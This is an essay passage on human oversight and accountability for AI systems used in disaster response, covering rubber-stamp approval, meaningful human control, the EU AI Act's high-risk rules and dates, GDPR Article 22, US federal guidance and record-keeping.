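An operator might have 20 seconds to approve or reject each of a system's recommendations about where to send rescue boats, with a screen that does not show the reasons. She would handle 1,440 recommendations in an eight-hour shift without a break. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, 72 of those recommendations are wrong, but she cannot tell which. If she rejected 72 at random, she would on average stop about four bad recommendations and 68 good ones. She would make fewer mistakes by approving everything, but then her only contribution would be to have her name recorded as the person who approved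 the decisions.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the Guardian that they spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military says its analysts must examine each target independently.

The boat operator can fairly answer for staying alert, for stopping a boat when the screen shows it going to a house on a hilltop, and for telling her supervisor that 20 seconds is too short. She cannot fairly answer for how the system ranks children against the elderly, or for an oxygen cylinder that a caller mentioned but the screen didn't show. The manager who set the pace should answer for it, and whoever bought a system that gives no reasons should answer for that choice. The operator's authority may also be weaker than it looks, because she will soon learn to approve if a supervisor questions all her rejections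 and none of her approvals.

In Mahanta and Johnson's own example, the human reviewers worked in much better conditions. Their article describes a tool that the organisation Data Friendly Space uses to compile crisis reports. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the tool took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary news. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it, and staff excluded it from the analysis meant for aid decisions. The reviewers knew the country, could see the sources and had time to read them. Mahanta and Johnson warn that people who do not understand a system can become "passive validators". Their claim about responsibility is sound for the reviewers in Myanmar but not for the boat operator. Having a human in the loop guarantees that somebody can be questioned, but that person may not be the one who should answer for the decision.

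### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s to distinguish real authority from a formality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it more precisely by setting two conditions.

One condition, called tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a council wants to get people to safety, a computer that orders an evacuation across a collapsed bridge fails this test.

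The other is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A threshold that an official chose years ago and nobody has reviewed since he retired may fail this test, even if it was a good choice at the time.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The Rotterdam barrier arguably meets both, since its engineers understand the rule, a public agency answers for it and a team can step in. The boat operator's system may meet neither, although a human approves every boat. Whether a person approves each action is therefore a poor test of control. Approval can still help where the person has relevant information that the system lacks, as a flood forecaster often does.

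SAPEA draws on later work in this tradition, which holds that people's roles and authority should match their abilities. It also reports finding no evidence yet on how much control is adequate for different uses of AI in crises. An agency could gather some evidence itself by planting known errors in a drill, running it at the pace and time of day of a real emergency, and counting how many errors the staff catch. If they caught three in 20, the agency should not tell people that human review protects them.

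### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities among them, and that triage emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, shows how broadly the Commission interprets the high-risk category. The category includes systems that rank calls to the emergency number 112, wildfire systems that trigger the dispatch of crews, and assistants that listen for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a human call-taker makes the decision. The cardiac arrest software tested in Copenhagen fits this last description. It excludes software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords, and software that models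 how a fire might spread or identifies areas prone to flooding. These examples are guidance, and courts may read the law differently. The Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May.

Point 5(d) may not cover the evacuation computer, because it would sound sirens and order residents to leave but would not dispatch any emergency service. SAPEA likewise notes that the annex does not cover general disaster warning systems unless they directly affect dispatch or public benefits. The Act also defines AI systems by their capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. It therefore probably would not cover the Rotterdam barrier's threshold or Stanford's vaccine formula. It might not cover a points score for rationing ventilators either, but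 it might cover a trained model that did the same job.

This makes some sense, because people can inspect a written rule more easily than a trained model. But whether the Act covers a system depends on its technique and purpose, not on how many lives are at stake, so a county cannot assume that an unregulated system is safe. The Act also exempts military, defence and national security uses. SAPEA warns that a government could escape the rules by treating a terrorist attack or a chemical release as a matter of national security.

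An agency can also take on a supplier's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, an organisation that adapts a general chatbot to rank emergency calls becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original supplier to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An official who does not read the terms of use could therefore leave the agency responsible for a model it did not build and cannot examine.

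### What the duty of oversight requires

Article 14 of the Act, reproduced with the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which implies that a high-risk system may have some autonomy. The wording does not go as far as SAPEA, which says that Article 14 explicitly prohibits high-risk systems with no human in the loop and that this rules out fully autonomous decisions even in time-critical disasters.

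Only one paragraph of the Act requires human approval before anyone acts. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and it forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for ambulance dispatch but did not. Automatic dispatch is also not among the practices banned in Article 5.

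Software that sends an ambulance while a dispatcher watches and can cancel it therefore seems compatible with Article 14, but a system that nobody could monitor or stop would not be. A system that acts within two seconds is a harder case, because Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system "in any particular situation" and nobody can do so in that time. But it requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a court might accept careful testing and the power to switch the system off between events. SAPEA's reading is stricter than the text, though it may be wise policy.

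Article 14 sets out the human oversight that suppliers must make possible, but it too barely addresses blame. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On a natural reading, an agency would itself be breaking the law if it gave its operator 20 seconds to decide and no reasons for the system's output, whatever she approved.

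### Urgent threats to life

Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must normally complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a national regulator authorise a system before the assessment is complete, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

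The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that civil protection authorities may start using the system without prior authorisation if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They must then request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs, but this cannot undo actions already taken on those outputs, such as sending a boat to the wrong village.

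The exception is narrow, because the regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight. It mainly saves time on procedure. Suppliers of emergency dispatch and triage systems carry out the assessment themselves, so skipping it removes less protection than skipping an independent assessment would. The more serious risk is that an agency will install an untested system during an emergency, when its staff have no time to learn how it fails.

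### The dates that now apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including dispatch and triage, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

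A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the supplier may keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If a supplier sold the first copy of a dispatch system in November 2027, an ambulance service could buy another copy in 2028 that met none of the new requirements.

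The Act also does not specify who must compensate a victim. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has been withdrawn. A new product liability directive partly fills the gap for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if the victim cannot prove negligence. The victim would still have to show that the software was defective, though courts may presume this when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. A model that makes errors at its published rate might not count as defective.

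### Decisions about one person's data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies, and for some systems it is stricter than the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it, in a separate package from the AI amendments.

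Article 22 hardly concerns a siren that warns a whole valley, because the siren makes no decision about any one person's data. It is more relevant to software that puts one caller behind another. SAPEA points out that the GDPR lets agencies process personal data to protect somebody's vital interests, and that its recitals mention disasters, but Article 22 has no exception for vital interests. Its exceptions are narrower still for health data, requiring either explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital would probably need legislation before it could let software alone triage patients. SAPEA's conclusion about autonomous decisions may therefore be close to right for triage, though because of Article 22 rather than Article 14.

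Having a person nominally approve decisions does not necessarily take them outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a system's rankings could still count as solely automated decisions even if an operator approves one every 20 seconds.

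### American federal rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services qualifies. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems.

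An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. This gives agencies more discretion in a crisis than Article 46 does, but it leaves the judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. It binds only federal agencies, so Kerr County could connect a model to its sirens without breaching it.

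### How human officials answer today

Critics sometimes compare automated decisions with an official who would pay for her mistakes and explain them truthfully. Real officials often do neither.

American law protects many emergency decisions from lawsuits. People generally cannot sue the federal government over choices that involve discretion and policy judgement, and the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, repeats this protection for disaster relief. In 2012 a federal appeals court relied on the discretion rule to reject claims over a shipping channel that had worsened the flooding of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. Texas bars claims over how public employees react to an emergency if the employees followed the relevant emergency laws or, where there were none, did not act recklessly. The usual justification is that officials who fear a lawsuit will make worse decisions, such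 as evacuating a town to protect themselves from liability.

The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the federal protection does not cover an employee who ignores a specific mandatory instruction, because such an instruction leaves no discretion to exercise. Choosing an evacuation threshold for an automated system looks like the kind of policy judgement it protects, but once the threshold is binding, an officer who overrides it may lose the protection, even if she had a good reason. An agency that wants officers to correct the system should therefore state, in the rule that sets the threshold, when they may depart from it.

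European officials can face criminal charges, as the Valencia investigation shows. After an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a senior civil protection official of manslaughter for falsely reassuring residents. Higher courts cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Criminal liability does not make European accountability better, because officials who fear prosecution may say as little as possible.

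Those who are immune from damages can still be questioned. Voters and employers can act on published findings like those about Kerr County, so the consequences that accountability requires do not have to come from a court.

Officials' explanations are also less reliable than they sound. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. They missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An official can similarly give an honest but wrong account of why she waited an hour. The log of a fixed rule would show which number crossed which threshold and when, but not why anybody chose that threshold. If the number was a trained model's forecast, the log would not explain the forecast either. A language model's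 written reasons need the same caution as the official's, because they may not describe what produced its answer.

### Records, approval and appeal

Good records would make both kinds of decision easier to question. For an evacuation system, the log should contain the forecast, the threshold, the software version, what the duty officer saw and any override with its reason. It should also include nights when the forecast came close to the threshold but the system gave no warning, because nobody would otherwise examine those cases. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a disaster, since the Swiss verdicts on Überlingen came five years after the collision. An agency should keep its logs at least until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

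SAPEA's review found that documentation for crisis tools is often informal or proprietary. Buyers have the most power to change this before they sign a contract, when they can insist that inquiries, courts and independent experts be allowed to examine the system. A county that accepts a trade-secret clause agrees that it won't be able to explain some of its decisions to its residents.

Prior approval of the weights and the threshold would identify who answers for the value judgements. The council would vote on them, name an official responsible for them, and set a date when they expire unless renewed. The duty officer would then answer for following the rule or for her reasons for departing from it, but not for the value it places on a life. A renewal date also helps to keep Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition satisfied after staff leave. Approval does not make a bad threshold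 good, and a council may vote for a figure it does not understand. Under the AI Act, public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office is to produce a template questionnaire for this assessment, which will help small agencies but could also encourage them to treat it as a formality.

An appeal process has to be fast enough for the decision it covers. An agency that wrongly refuses someone emergency cash can correct the mistake by paying late, but a family stranded on a roof needs a phone number that reaches someone who has the authority to redirect a boat and the time to listen. If the boat never comes, surviving relatives can only seek an explanation and compensation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously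 affects them. People can use this right only if they know a decision was made, so an agency that uses software to prioritise rescues should tell callers that it does, and should later contact the families it reached last.
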